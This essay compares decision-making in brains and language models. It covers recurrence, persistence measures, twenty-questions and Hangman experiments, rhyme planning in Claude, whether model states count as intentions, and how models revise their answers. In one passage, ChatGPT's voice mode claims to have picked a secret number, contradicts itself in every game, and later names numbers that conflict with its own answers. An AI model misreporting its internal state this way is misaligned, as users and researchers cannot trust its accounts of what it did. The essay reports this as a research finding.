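Within a single forward pass, a transformer is feedforward. At each layer, attention lets a position use what earlier positions computed in lower layers, so nothing from a late layer can reach an early one. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a story about Fred, who gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly took this to be a river bank, but it then said Fred would very likely find an ATM there. Experiments on Gemma-2-9B suggest why. That model worked out which kind of bank it was only in its deeper layers, so its early layers couldn't use the result when they processed later words. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

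A model can get around the limit by writing a token. The token enters the next pass at the first layer, so a result from the deepest layer can reach the earliest one as text. Generation is therefore recurrent from token to token, and a chain of thought uses this loop heavily.

Researchers disagree about whether anything except text carries over from one generation step to the next. To save time, the software keeps a key-value cache, which stores the vectors that attention reads from earlier positions. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats this cache as a true internal state because it contains everything the network needs from the past. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) holds that only the text really persists, because the text determines the cache.

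Both descriptions are partly right. The software could rebuild a deleted cache from the text, whereas nobody could rebuild the state of a rat's brain from a list of clicks and movements. But the cache still affects what the model does next. When Shan and colleagues copied activity from one list item to another, the model skipped a record even though the text hadn't changed.

Some language models also add an internal loop. *T^2MLR* (2026) describes a transformer that feeds a vector from its middle layers directly into the next token's pass. A single pass of the models discussed below is feedforward, but that isn't true of every language model.

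### Separating input from self-generated change

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, a preprint whose second version appeared in October 2026, makes the most direct comparison between brains and language models. It reanalyzes recordings from rats and monkeys and applies the same measures to five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The method, from Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *InputDSA*, describes a system's activity with the linear model

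$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + \text{noise}$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, boiled down to a few numbers, and $u_t$ is the input. The matrix $A$ describes how the state would change without input, and $B$ describes what the input adds.

The size of the largest eigenvalue of $A$ measures persistence. It is the factor by which the slowest-fading pattern of activity shrinks at each step when there is no input. After ten steps, about 35% of the pattern is left if the factor is 0.9, and about 0.1% if it is 0.5.

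The preprint also measures how much of the change comes from each source. It first predicts the next state from the input alone, and then from the input and the current state together. The improvement is the self-generated share,

$$R^2(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t) - R^2(x_{t+1} \mid u_t)$$

where $R^2$ is the fraction of the variation that a prediction explains.

| System and task | Explained by input | Self-generated share |
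|---|---|---|
| Rats deciding whether to wait for a reward | 10% | 73% |
| Monkeys moving mentally between hidden landmarks | 0.2% | 24% |
| Rats listening to clicks | Under 8% | About 27% |
| Language models processing two-step facts | 48–56% | 26–33% |

The self-generated share was larger than the share explained by input in all three sets of brain recordings, and smaller in all five models. The preprint therefore calls the brains autonomous-dominated and the models input-dominated.

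These labels suggest a bigger contrast than the figures support. The self-generated share in the models was about the same as in the monkeys and the click-task rats. The levels aren't strictly comparable, but the labels differ for these systems mainly because input explained much more in the models. How much input explains depends on what the researcher counts as input. For the models, it was eight numbers summarizing the actual tokens, while for the brains it was two numbers calculated from the task, such as one based on the size of the offered reward. A brain area also receives signals from other areas, and the method can attribute their effects to the area itself.

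When the author cut the models' input from eight numbers to two, the share that input explained fell from 56% to 19% in one model and from 58% to 20% in another. Both models then counted as autonomous-dominated, like the brains. The author didn't repeat this test on the other three models. Expanding the input for the reward-task rats from two numbers to eight raised its share only from 8.6% to 13.8%, so the rats still counted as autonomous-dominated. The difference between brains and models therefore remains when both inputs have eight dimensions. The comparison is still uneven, because the rats' eight numbers all describe time and a single reward offer, while the models' eight come from the text itself.

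The preprint also tested whether the self-generated share rises when a task requires inference. It rose in 24 of 31 rats, though by less than one percentage point, and in only one of the five models, Llama-3.1-8B. But the share also depends on the strength of the input. In the other four models, input explained more during inference, so their results may reflect that increase rather than a lack of self-generated activity.

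### What happens after a commitment

For the click task, the author used the commitment times Luo and colleagues estimated. Persistence was about 0.90 before the commitment and rose to about 0.93 within 250 milliseconds after it. If these values are exact, a disturbance would take about 165 milliseconds to fade by half before the commitment and about 240 after it. The author trusts the direction of the change more than the exact values.

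The rise appeared in 75 of 115 recording sessions, with a median of 0.016 across all 115. When the author aligned the recordings to the start of the sound instead, the median rise was only 0.002. This suggests that the change accompanies the commitment, but the difference between the two alignments varied with the time windows and wasn't reliable across rats. The finding also isn't an independent discovery, because the commitment times came from the same neural recordings, and Huang, Ostrow and colleagues had already found slower decay after commitment in four of the rats.

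To look for a similar rise in language models, the author had them complete statements and measured persistence across the generated tokens, before and after the answer. No model showed a significant rise, either in a first attempt or in a follow-up with longer texts. But most estimates were positive, and even the narrowest confidence interval was 0.5 wide, compared with a rise of about 0.03 in the rats. The author states that the test "could neither detect nor exclude a rise of the cortical size", so it provides almost no evidence that models lack one.

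Even with a better measurement, the comparison would have a problem. A rat has to hold its choice until it is allowed to move, but the models' task ended once they had written the answer, so nothing required them to keep the choice available. The answers were also short, and the author didn't test models that reason at length.

### Six networks on one task

To test whether architecture matters, the author trained small networks on a simulated version of the click task. Three designs were recurrent and three were feedforward, including a transformer. All six reached nearly the same accuracy. The author counted a network as committed once it gave one side a probability of 90% and never again favored the other, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' definition of a settling point.

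In one version of the task, a silent delay separated the last click from the answer. The median change in persistence at commitment was between +0.008 and +0.116 for the recurrent designs, and between −0.017 and +0.003 for the feedforward ones. If architecture made no difference, the three recurrent designs would have the three largest changes by chance one time in 20. Without the delay, the recurrent networks still had a larger rise as a group, but one feedforward design had a rise of 0.044, a larger rise than two of the three recurrent designs had.

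The delay probably matters because a recurrent network has to keep its choice, or the evidence for it, in its own activity during the silence. The feedforward networks still had the clicks in their input, so they could compute the answer again at every step. A language model answering a question about a text is in a similar position, because the text remains in its input.

### Other comparisons

Independent work also links recurrence to accumulating evidence. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) trained artificial agents to judge the direction of motion from raw pixels. About 73% of the units in the recurrent layer added up evidence over time, whereas units in agents without recurrence responded to the current motion.

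Other researchers have compared a transformer's layers with human response times. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) gave people and a 24-layer vision transformer the same task of finding the odd one out. For each trial, the researchers found the earliest layer from which the model's answer stayed correct. People took about 31 milliseconds longer for each additional layer the model needed. The correlation was 0.80, but the researchers calculated it from averages over groups of trials, which usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is on single trials.

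*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) found a related pattern in 20 language models. When a question had a tempting wrong answer that should cause conflict in people, the models tended to favor that answer in early layers and drop it later. Changes between layers also helped predict human processing beyond what the final output alone could predict. Such parallels don't require recurrence, because a feedforward network can carry out in successive layers the steps that a recurrent network carries out over time, as in the eight-digit example.

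The parallel between brains and language models is limited. *Exploring Similarity between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* (2025) compared a model's layers with electrical recordings from people reading Chinese, and found that brain activity changed continuously while the model changed in late bursts. *Path to Intelligence* (2025) reports a closer match. A linear transformation of a language model's internal states approximated the brain activity of people preparing a response. But such a transformation can succeed whenever two systems contain similar information, even if they produce it differently, so it doesn't show that their dynamics are alike.

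### Does a decision require a loop?

Recurrence is not among the six criteria for a decision. Suppose a surgeon replaced the circuits a rat uses in the click task with a feedforward implant that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain. The rat would still weigh the clicks, stop responding to them at the same moment as before and turn the same way, so it would pass the neuroscientists' main test of commitment. It would be strange to say the rat had not decided just because activity in the implant never looped back.

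A feedforward copy made by unrolling a recurrent network goes through the same intermediate states as the original, and each state helps to cause the next. So we can say that the copy decides if the original does without treating the inside of a system as irrelevant, and without having to say the same of Ned Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table. A different feedforward network with the same outputs might skip those intermediate states. Whether it decides would then depend on what it does instead, and we couldn't tell that from its behavior alone.

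Recurrence is more relevant to stability in Bratman's sense. A recurrent network can keep a choice after the evidence has gone, whereas a feedforward network that rereads the evidence may only be reaching its conclusion again. But a feedforward chain can also pass a choice along for as many steps as it has stages, and a language model can write its choice down and read it later. So the difference in dynamics affects how a system could keep a decision, and for how long, more than whether it can make one.

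### Theories that tie consciousness to recurrence

Recurrent processing theory, a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, holds that the first sweep of activity through the brain's visual areas is unconscious and that experience requires local feedback. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the theory predicts a purely feedforward AI system would stay unconscious however intelligent it became. Its proponents also have to explain why feedback is common in brain circuits that nobody associates with consciousness.

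Integrated information theory measures how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and gives every feedforward system a score of zero. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* holds that a feedforward system could match any behavior of a conscious one without having any experience.

Doerig and colleagues aimed their argument at these two theories. The person with the implant gives the same reports about sounds as before. If proponents of a theory accept that this person still hears consciously, then recurrence wasn't necessary. If they deny it, no report could ever prove them wrong. Recording from the implant would reveal its wiring, but the dispute is about whether that wiring matters for consciousness. Theories that define consciousness by a function, such as making information available throughout the brain, avoid the problem because a feedforward network can perform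 the same function.

Critics dispute how sharp that distinction is. *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that both theories allow consciousness in non-biological systems with the right abstract structure, so they may be compatible with functionalism after all. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply with a further objection to integrated information theory, which starts from people's reports of their experience but also implies that those reports would be the same whether or not the experience was there.

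Research on decisions doesn't face the same impasse, because researchers can use behavior to establish that late evidence no longer affects the choice, and then record how each system brings this about. If a rat and a feedforward network do it differently, researchers have found two mechanisms. Whether the rat or the network counts as a decision-maker doesn't have to depend on a property that no behavior could reveal.

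The measurements in *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* can't settle the debate about consciousness either, and the preprint doesn't claim they can. A rat may commit to a side without being conscious of its choice. According to integrated information theory, dynamics are the wrong thing to measure, because two systems can go through identical sequences of states and still differ in integrated information (*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, 2025). Under the theory, consciousness also depends on the computer's physical organization, so adding a loop to a language model's software wouldn't necessarily change whether the system counts as conscious.

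In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers treats the lack of recurrence as a serious but not decisive objection to consciousness in language models. Some forms of consciousness may involve no memory and need no feedback, and some language models are recurrent. A language model also takes each token it writes back in as input, which might count as recurrence, but Lamme's theory concerns feedback between neighboring stages of processing.

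## Does a model keep to a plan or an unspoken choice?

A person can make a choice without telling anyone. Nadia told nobody when she chose Leeds on Thursday evening, but the choice guided her search for a flat. A language model would need a similar state to hold a plan or an unspoken choice over many tokens. Guessing games are a simple way to look for such a state.

### Twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot told to think of an object doesn't settle on one. Each answer it gives fits its earlier ones, but many objects may fit them all. The paper describes these possible objects as being "in superposition", with each answer narrowing the range.

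Any user can test this with a guessing game. Suppose a chatbot has answered that its secret object is metal, smaller than a book and usually found in a kitchen. When the player gives up, the chatbot says the object was a spoon. The player then regenerates the reply, which runs the model again from the same text, and this time the chatbot names a corkscrew. If it had chosen a spoon at the start, it should have named a spoon both times.

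The test can show that the chatbot had not settled on an object before the reveal, but not that it had. With greedy decoding, the chatbot would name the same object every time, even if nothing had singled out that object beforehand.

Shanahan and colleagues extend the argument to the character a chatbot plays. They compare the chatbot to an improvising performer who narrows a range of possible characters as the scene goes on. Their account mainly concerns models before developers train them to behave like a particular assistant. That training can make one character far more likely in every conversation, so a chatbot may have a stable manner without having chosen an object.

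### Why consistent answers aren't enough

In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) had models choose a secret noun from a list of 80 to 100 and answer up to 20 questions about it. A model lost only if it contradicted itself. Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded in 95.5% of games, and the cheaper Flash-Lite version in 82.5%.

A host with no secret object could get a perfect score. Suppose eight objects fit all the answers so far, and three of them are metal. If the host picked an object at random before the game, it is equally likely to be any of the eight, so the chance of a "yes" to "Is it metal?" is 3/8. A host with nothing in mind can pick one of the eight at random, answer for that object and then forget it, which also gives a 3/8 chance of a "yes". Since this holds for every question, the two hosts produce any given series of answers equally often.

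Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, confirmed this by simulating a number game. The host is supposed to pick a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. There are 27,216 possible numbers, and a simulated player needed 5.92 guesses on average whether or not the host had picked one. But a host without a number has to check every reply against the whole game so far. A host that skipped this check on one turn in 20 contradicted itself in 12% of games.

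They also played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. It claimed to have picked a number each time, but it contradicted itself in every game, with the first contradiction coming between turns 4 and 7. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility. When the player guessed 73685, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end of each game, it said in one game that it had forgotten. In each of the other four, it named a number that conflicted with most of its answers.

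Contradictions don't prove there was no number, because a host with a fixed number could score guesses incorrectly. A more direct method is to ask for the secret during the game. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly select one of ten numbers or ten named things. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked for the secret in the copy, so the question couldn't affect the game.

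GPT-4o's target changed on 43% of turns when it was a number and 23% when it was a named thing, and it changed at least once in every game. Yet the model that judged GPT-4o's answers found no contradictions. The researchers ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. They happened because the questions and answers altered the text, which made a different target the most likely. Reasoning versions of three other models did no better overall, with targets that changed less often in some conditions and more often in others.

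### What can persist without a note?

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that such failures are unavoidable for an agent that has only the visible conversation. In Hangman, the host picks a word and the player guesses its letters. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle", and the player guesses "z". The correct reply is "no" for "planet" and "yes" for "puzzle". The agent has the same text in either case, so its probability of answering "yes" is the same for both words, and it can't be reliably correct for both.

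The proof assumes that the secret could be either word while the text stays the same. This is true of a word drawn at random and never written down, but not of an agent that always plays "planet" or derives its word from the player's opening message by a fixed rule. Such an agent could answer every guess correctly without revealing its word. The proof therefore rules out remembering an unwritten random draw, but not every unspoken choice.

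Kocakir and Ugurdag make a similar argument about hardware. They conclude that a number the model never writes leaves no trace in the key-value cache, because the cache depends only on the text. This conclusion is too strong for the same reason. While a model writes "I've picked a number", its network may compute a preference for 73685, and later passes could read that preference from the cache. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, from Anthropic, reports that models have some ability to recall their earlier internal activity and distinguish it from text they were given.

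A stable unspoken preference is therefore possible in principle, and training can bring a model closer to having one. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to those at the first turn. Its target then changed on 14% of turns instead of 37%, although it still changed at least once in 95% of games. The judge found contradictions in every game both before and after this training. Since a steadier target didn't make the answers consistent, the target probably had little effect on them.

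### What a private note changes

The easiest way for a model to keep a secret choice in a guessing game is to write it where the player can't see it. Shanahan and colleagues accept that a hidden monologue would fix the object, and reasoning models already produce one. But many chat systems discard the reasoning after each reply, so the choice can be lost. Baldelli and colleagues saw this happen in a game of Hangman with Gemini 3, which displays a summary of its reasoning. The model chose "galaxy" on the first turn. When the player asked whether the word contained an "A", it reasoned as if the word were "jungle" and answered no.

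To measure how much a private record helps, they stopped games after four turns and made several copies of each. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the revealed word or another candidate that fitted the game equally well. The model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. They also tested a medical version, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. The table shows the range across four models, with 50 games for each.

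| What the model could use | Passed in Hangman | Passed in the medical game |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A short note, updated every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

(The lowest scores with a record in the medical game come from one model, Qwen3-32B, which tended to give the illness away.)

If the model has written its secret in a note, the secret stays available however the conversation continues, so regenerating the reveal should give the same object. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, some newer systems, including those for recent Claude models, keep earlier reasoning. Whether a chatbot can fix on an object in twenty questions now depends on whether its system keeps the reasoning and the model writes an object there. People who host Hangman often write the word down too, so relying on a note is no reason to deny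 that the model has made a choice.

But a note doesn't ensure that the model keeps its original choice. The test compares copies made at the same moment, so a model that replaced "planet" with "puzzle" in its note on the third turn could still pass, provided both words fitted the game. The high scores show that the answers depend on the note, but not that the word has stayed the same since the start.

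A model may also fail to keep a note at all. When Baldelli and colleagues let models decide when to update the note, scores in Hangman fell to between 12% and 78%. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose having separate software draw the number, score the guesses and publish a coded fingerprint of the number before the game, so that the player could check the number afterwards. This would guarantee a fixed number, but the software would choose it and the model would only announce the scores.

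### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A secret word in a game doesn't affect what the model writes until somebody asks about it. A rhyme is different, because the rest of the line has to lead up to it. In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that Claude was writing word by word without much forethought.

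Researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line of a rhyming poem. When they suppressed this activity, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme also changed. When they added activity for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the "habit" example to distinguish planning from improvisation.

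The change to the earlier words matters because a network can represent a future word without planning for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a network may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas". But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning. By contrast, the model writes "like a starving" to lead up to "rabbit".

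Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on short sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the planned word "accountant" calls for "an". Only the largest model wrote "an" reliably when it was needed. Amplifying the activity for the planned word made the correct article much more likely in cases the models had got wrong. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones didn't use it to shape the words before it.

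Other studies give different answers about how far ahead models plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes at the line break to predict a rhyme about eight tokens later. In larger models, these probes did far better than probes predicting words at the same distance in ordinary text, though this doesn't show that the network used the information. *What's the plan?* reports both forward and backward planning of rhymes in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It looked for a family of rhyming words rather than a particular word, which may partly explain why its results differ from Hanna and Ameisen's. A network could choose a sound at the line break and the word later.

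*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no sign of an early choice in small open models. Interventions at the line break had no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 lines. They almost completely determined the next token, but their effect disappeared within six words. The paper also points out that Anthropic's study found activity for planned words in only about half of its poems. Model size may explain the conflicting results, since Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is probably much larger.

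Researchers know little about plans for anything other than rhymes. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for similar activity in code and in writing about food, but found no clusters distinct enough for its method to work on. Models may still plan in these areas in a form the method can't detect.

### Is the "rabbit" activity an intention?

In the preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Iwan Williams compares two kinds of internal activity with human intentions. One is the "rabbit" activity, and the other is a function vector, which represents a task. For example, a model that reads "rich, poor, young, old, up" continues with "down", and researchers can extract the activity that represents finding opposites. When they add this activity while the model is processing "common", the model writes "rare".

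Williams uses five tests for intention, which he explained on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. An intention has a directive function, meaning that it serves to bring something about. It can concern the distant future, and it can be abstract, like an intention to find a well-paid job. It also involves commitment and guides planning.

The "rabbit" activity seems to pass the test of directive function, because adding it changes what the model writes. But a heart's function is to pump blood partly because pumping blood is why hearts evolved, and Williams asks whether the activity has a comparable history. In its first round of training, a network only predicts existing text, so the activity may have developed because it helped with prediction, and its effect on the model's own writing may be a side effect. Later training on text the model generates could give the activity a directive function in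 this stronger sense.

Williams finds fairly good evidence for some distance in time and some abstraction. The evidence for planning is also fairly strong, because in the couplet the need for a rhyme activates suitable words and the selected word shapes the line. The evidence for commitment is weakest, because the network represented "habit" as well as "rabbit" at the line break, and both influenced what came next. An intention is supposed to settle on one option, but this activity only makes some options more likely. Williams concludes that the activity resembles an intention in many respects but differs in important ones.

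His point about commitment shows that the network hadn't settled on "rabbit" at the line break, but it might have done so later, just as an animal's brain can prepare several actions before it commits to one. To find out, researchers would have to follow the activity for both words through the line and see whether one drops out. Even if one did, the text might be the cause. Once the model has written "like a starving", "rabbit" fits and "habit" doesn't, so the network doesn't need a lasting state to rule out "habit".

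### Bratman's conditions

For Bratman, an intention must control conduct, guide reasoning about means, fit with other plans and resist reconsideration. The evidence that language models meet these conditions is uneven.

| Condition | Secret word or number | Planned rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Controls conduct | Strong evidence with a note, little without one | Good evidence in Claude, mixed in smaller models |
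| Guides reasoning about means | Hardly applies, since the host only answers questions | Some evidence, from the words before the rhyme |
| Fits with other plans | No test | No direct test, but rival rhymes were active together |
| Resists reconsideration | Fails without a note, no test with one | No test |

Models without a note fail the last condition badly. GPT-4o's target changed even though nothing in the conversation gave it a reason to change. One could also say that GPT-4o never had a target and made one up whenever somebody asked. Either way, it had no intention to keep to one target.

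Suppressing the "rabbit" activity doesn't test resistance, because it removes the state instead of introducing a reason to abandon it. Finding the same activity throughout the second line wouldn't show that the model keeps to a plan either, because the first line stays in the text and the network could use it to select "rabbit" again at every token.

The shop's chatbot could provide a better test. Suppose it has written a private plan to end its reply with an offer of store credit, and has written half the reply accordingly. New information then makes free delivery a slightly better offer. Copies of the chatbot that receive all the facts at the start, with no plan, would offer free delivery. If the original chatbot has an intention, it should normally stay with store credit, because the small gain isn't worth rewriting the reply. But if the new information is that the customer can't use store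 credit, it should change the offer. Keeping the plan in the first case and dropping it in the second would be evidence of the kind of stability Bratman describes. The comparison with fresh copies would rule out the possibility that the chatbot was just working out the best offer again.

Plans that take an agent many steps to carry out would be even more revealing, because later steps depend on earlier ones, but researchers don't yet have a reliable way to study them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems.

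### Is a disposition enough?

One might object that these tests demand something people don't have either. Nadia doesn't think about Leeds all weekend, but she still counts as intending to move there because she would, for example, turn down a flat in Bristol or correct a friend who assumed she was staying. If her commitment is only a disposition to act consistently, a chatbot that always gives consistent answers seems to be committed too. Friedman and Duede are sympathetic to part of this objection, since they want claims about a model's mental states to rest on its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both dispositions to act and internal representations.

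The objection is right that a commitment can consist of dispositions, but it fails to distinguish between two different ones. A host with nothing in mind is disposed to give answers that fit some object, and which object depends on how the game goes. A host who has thought of a spoon is disposed to give answers that fit a spoon, however the game goes. Researchers can't tell the two apart in a single game, but they can if they copy the game and continue it in different ways. The first host may end up with a spoon in one copy and a corkscrew in another, while the second always ends up with a spoon. So even if commitment is just a disposition, a chatbot that only keeps its answers consistent isn't committed to an object.

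A chatbot with a private note can have the second disposition, and on this view its commitment could be as real as a person's in the same game. A chatbot that plays "planet" in every game of Hangman because of its training can have this disposition too. It sticks to that word but never chose it over another, much like a shopper who always takes the left-hand can. To tell whether it made a choice in this game, we would need to know whether it could have played a different word, and whether it would then have stuck to that word just as firmly.

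## Can a model take back what it has written or done?

Someone who has chosen a secret word for Hangman can keep to it firmly and still be able to change it, so commitment does not require irreversibility. In language model generation, "irreversible" can describe a record (a written token stays in the text), an effect on the world (a refund leaves the shop's account) or a choice, and none of these is the same as commitment.

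When Nadia signs with Leeds on Friday, her signature creates a permanent record. The firm then rejects its other candidate, who takes a job abroad, and Nadia can't undo that effect. But she can still reverse her choice if the firm cuts the salary on Saturday.

A choice can be a commitment even if it can be revised. Bratman's intentions resist reconsideration but should give way to a good enough reason, so a state that nothing could change would have only the first of these properties. *The Compass of Commitment*, a 2025 review, points out that people sometimes stay committed by "gritting their teeth" and suppressing movements that conflict with their goal. They wouldn't need this effort if they couldn't go back on the choice.

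Irreversibility isn't enough for commitment either. If a glass slips out of Nadia's hand and breaks, the damage is as permanent as if she had thrown it on purpose, but she hasn't decided anything.

### Changing course in mid-reach

People can revise a choice while carrying it out. In *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009), three people judged which way a patch of dots was moving and pushed a handle to a target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. In some trials, the hand started towards one target, then curved to the other. Most of these changes corrected a mistake.

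The participants saw nothing new after they began to move, but signals take time to travel from eye to hand. The last 300 to 400 milliseconds of the display therefore came too late to affect the initial choice. Because the dots moved partly at random, the researchers could check which side each moment of the display had favored. The early fluctuations favored the target the hand first headed for. When people changed their minds, the late fluctuations tended to favor the other target.

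To explain this, Resulaj and colleagues extended the drift-diffusion model. In their version, the running total keeps changing after it reaches a bound and the hand starts moving, as the remaining evidence comes in. The hand changes course only if the total reaches a new bound on the other side of zero before a deadline. A person who cared only about accuracy would wait for all the evidence and switch whenever it favored the other side, even slightly. The participants switched less often. They seem to have behaved like Bratman's theatergoer, who doesn't leave for the concert if the gain is too small to justify the trouble.

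If so, people should switch less when switching takes more effort. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* (Burk, Ingram and colleagues, 2014) tested this on four people by moving the targets further apart. Changes of mind became less common overall, and in three of the four people individually, while initial choices stayed much the same. Even with the closest targets, people changed their minds on only 1% to 5% of trials. A force that resisted the hand as it crossed between the targets had no significant effect, though it may have been too weak. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people demanded more evidence before switching or stopped considering evidence sooner.

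Late evidence doesn't explain every change of mind. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) told 11 people to respond only after the dots had disappeared. The participants still changed their minds in 3% of trials, usually too late for signals in transit to have caused the change. These changes mostly followed slow initial responses, and the researchers suggest that the brain was monitoring its own uncertainty. When the motion was fairly clear, the changes corrected more errors than they introduced. People can therefore improve a choice by processing the same evidence further.

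A change of mind may be a second decision. Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, recorded from electrodes implanted in patients with epilepsy. The patients answered with a computer mouse while the dots stayed on the screen, and they changed the mouse's direction in 9.64% of trials. Activity in the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex, seemed to keep tracking evidence after the mouse started to move. Before a change of direction, it rose much as it did before an initial choice. The researchers urge caution because they had few such trials, and the similarity was not significant at the recording sites that best matched evidence accumulation when these were analyzed alone.

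### The point of no return

Eye movements are too fast to redirect in this way. Resulaj and colleagues note that a person who realizes they are looking towards the wrong target can only regret it, because the eye is already on its way. A person can still change their mind about the target after it is too late to change the movement.

An experiment by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) measured when it becomes too late to cancel a movement. As *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes it, ten people played a game against a computer. They won a point for pressing a floor button with one foot while a light was green, and lost one for pressing it after the light turned red. The computer monitored their brain activity for the readiness potential, a slow signal that can start more than a second before a voluntary movement. When it detected the signal, it turned the light red.

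People rarely moved if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before their leg muscles became active. If it changed later, they couldn't avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before pressing the button. The transition was gradual, and the point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next. *Probing for Intentions* cites an estimate of about 130 milliseconds from another method.

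When a person didn't move after an early red light, they might have cancelled a movement or never been about to make one. In 40% of trials, the computer recorded its prediction without changing the light, and many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a real movement. A separate sign of preparation in the brain also appeared in the ambiguous trials. So at least some of the time, people cancelled a movement they had begun to prepare.

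The point of no return is therefore a poor marker of when someone decides. The rats in the click task sometimes committed to a side a second or more before moving, early enough that a person could still have cancelled the movement. A player who sees the red light 100 milliseconds before moving may want to stop even as their foot starts to move.

### Correcting by writing more

A language model that generates text in the usual way can only add to what it has written. If the shop's chatbot writes "No" and then works out that 26 days is less than 30, it can't delete the "No". Like a speaker, it can only correct itself by adding something, such as "Actually, yes", and every later pass will receive both answers.

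However, a model can be less likely to change its answer when that answer remains in the conversation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then let it reconsider, sometimes with advice that supposedly came from another model of known accuracy. In half of the conditions, they replaced its first answer in the conversation with "xx".

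| Advice | Changed when the first answer was visible | Changed when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary advice | 39% | 85% |
| All conditions together | 13% | 33% |

When the model could see its answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer. But when the researchers inserted a wrong answer to an easy question about even numbers, the model usually corrected it, so it wasn't simply copying.

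This experiment comes close to the comparison with fresh copies that would reveal an intention in Bratman's sense. When the first answer was hidden, the model had the same facts but no earlier choice to keep to. When the answer was visible, the model kept to it more firmly than those facts alone would explain, though it changed its answer more often as the adviser's stated accuracy rose. But such persistence is a fault on a factual question like this one, because seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence without telling it anything new about the city. The model also gave contrary advice too much weight. When the first answer was hidden, it changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have.

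### How often does checking change the answer?

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer after they produce it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight models. It divided the text after the first answer into stretches, each ending where the model stated an answer again. More than 90% of these stretches left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Together, the stretches took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The 2% figure makes checking look worse than it is, because many first answers were already right. But *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format.

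Asking a model to reconsider can also do harm. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on up to three sets of questions. A second attempt lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school math and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. If $A$ is the initial accuracy, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

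$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH$$

Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89% of the reading questions correctly. It then corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right ones to wrong ones, so its accuracy changed by 0.11 × 0.35 − 0.89 × 0.054, a loss of about one percentage point. At the same rates, a model that started at 50% would have gained about 15 points. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model can't recognize its mistakes, since an accurate model has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that it could change.

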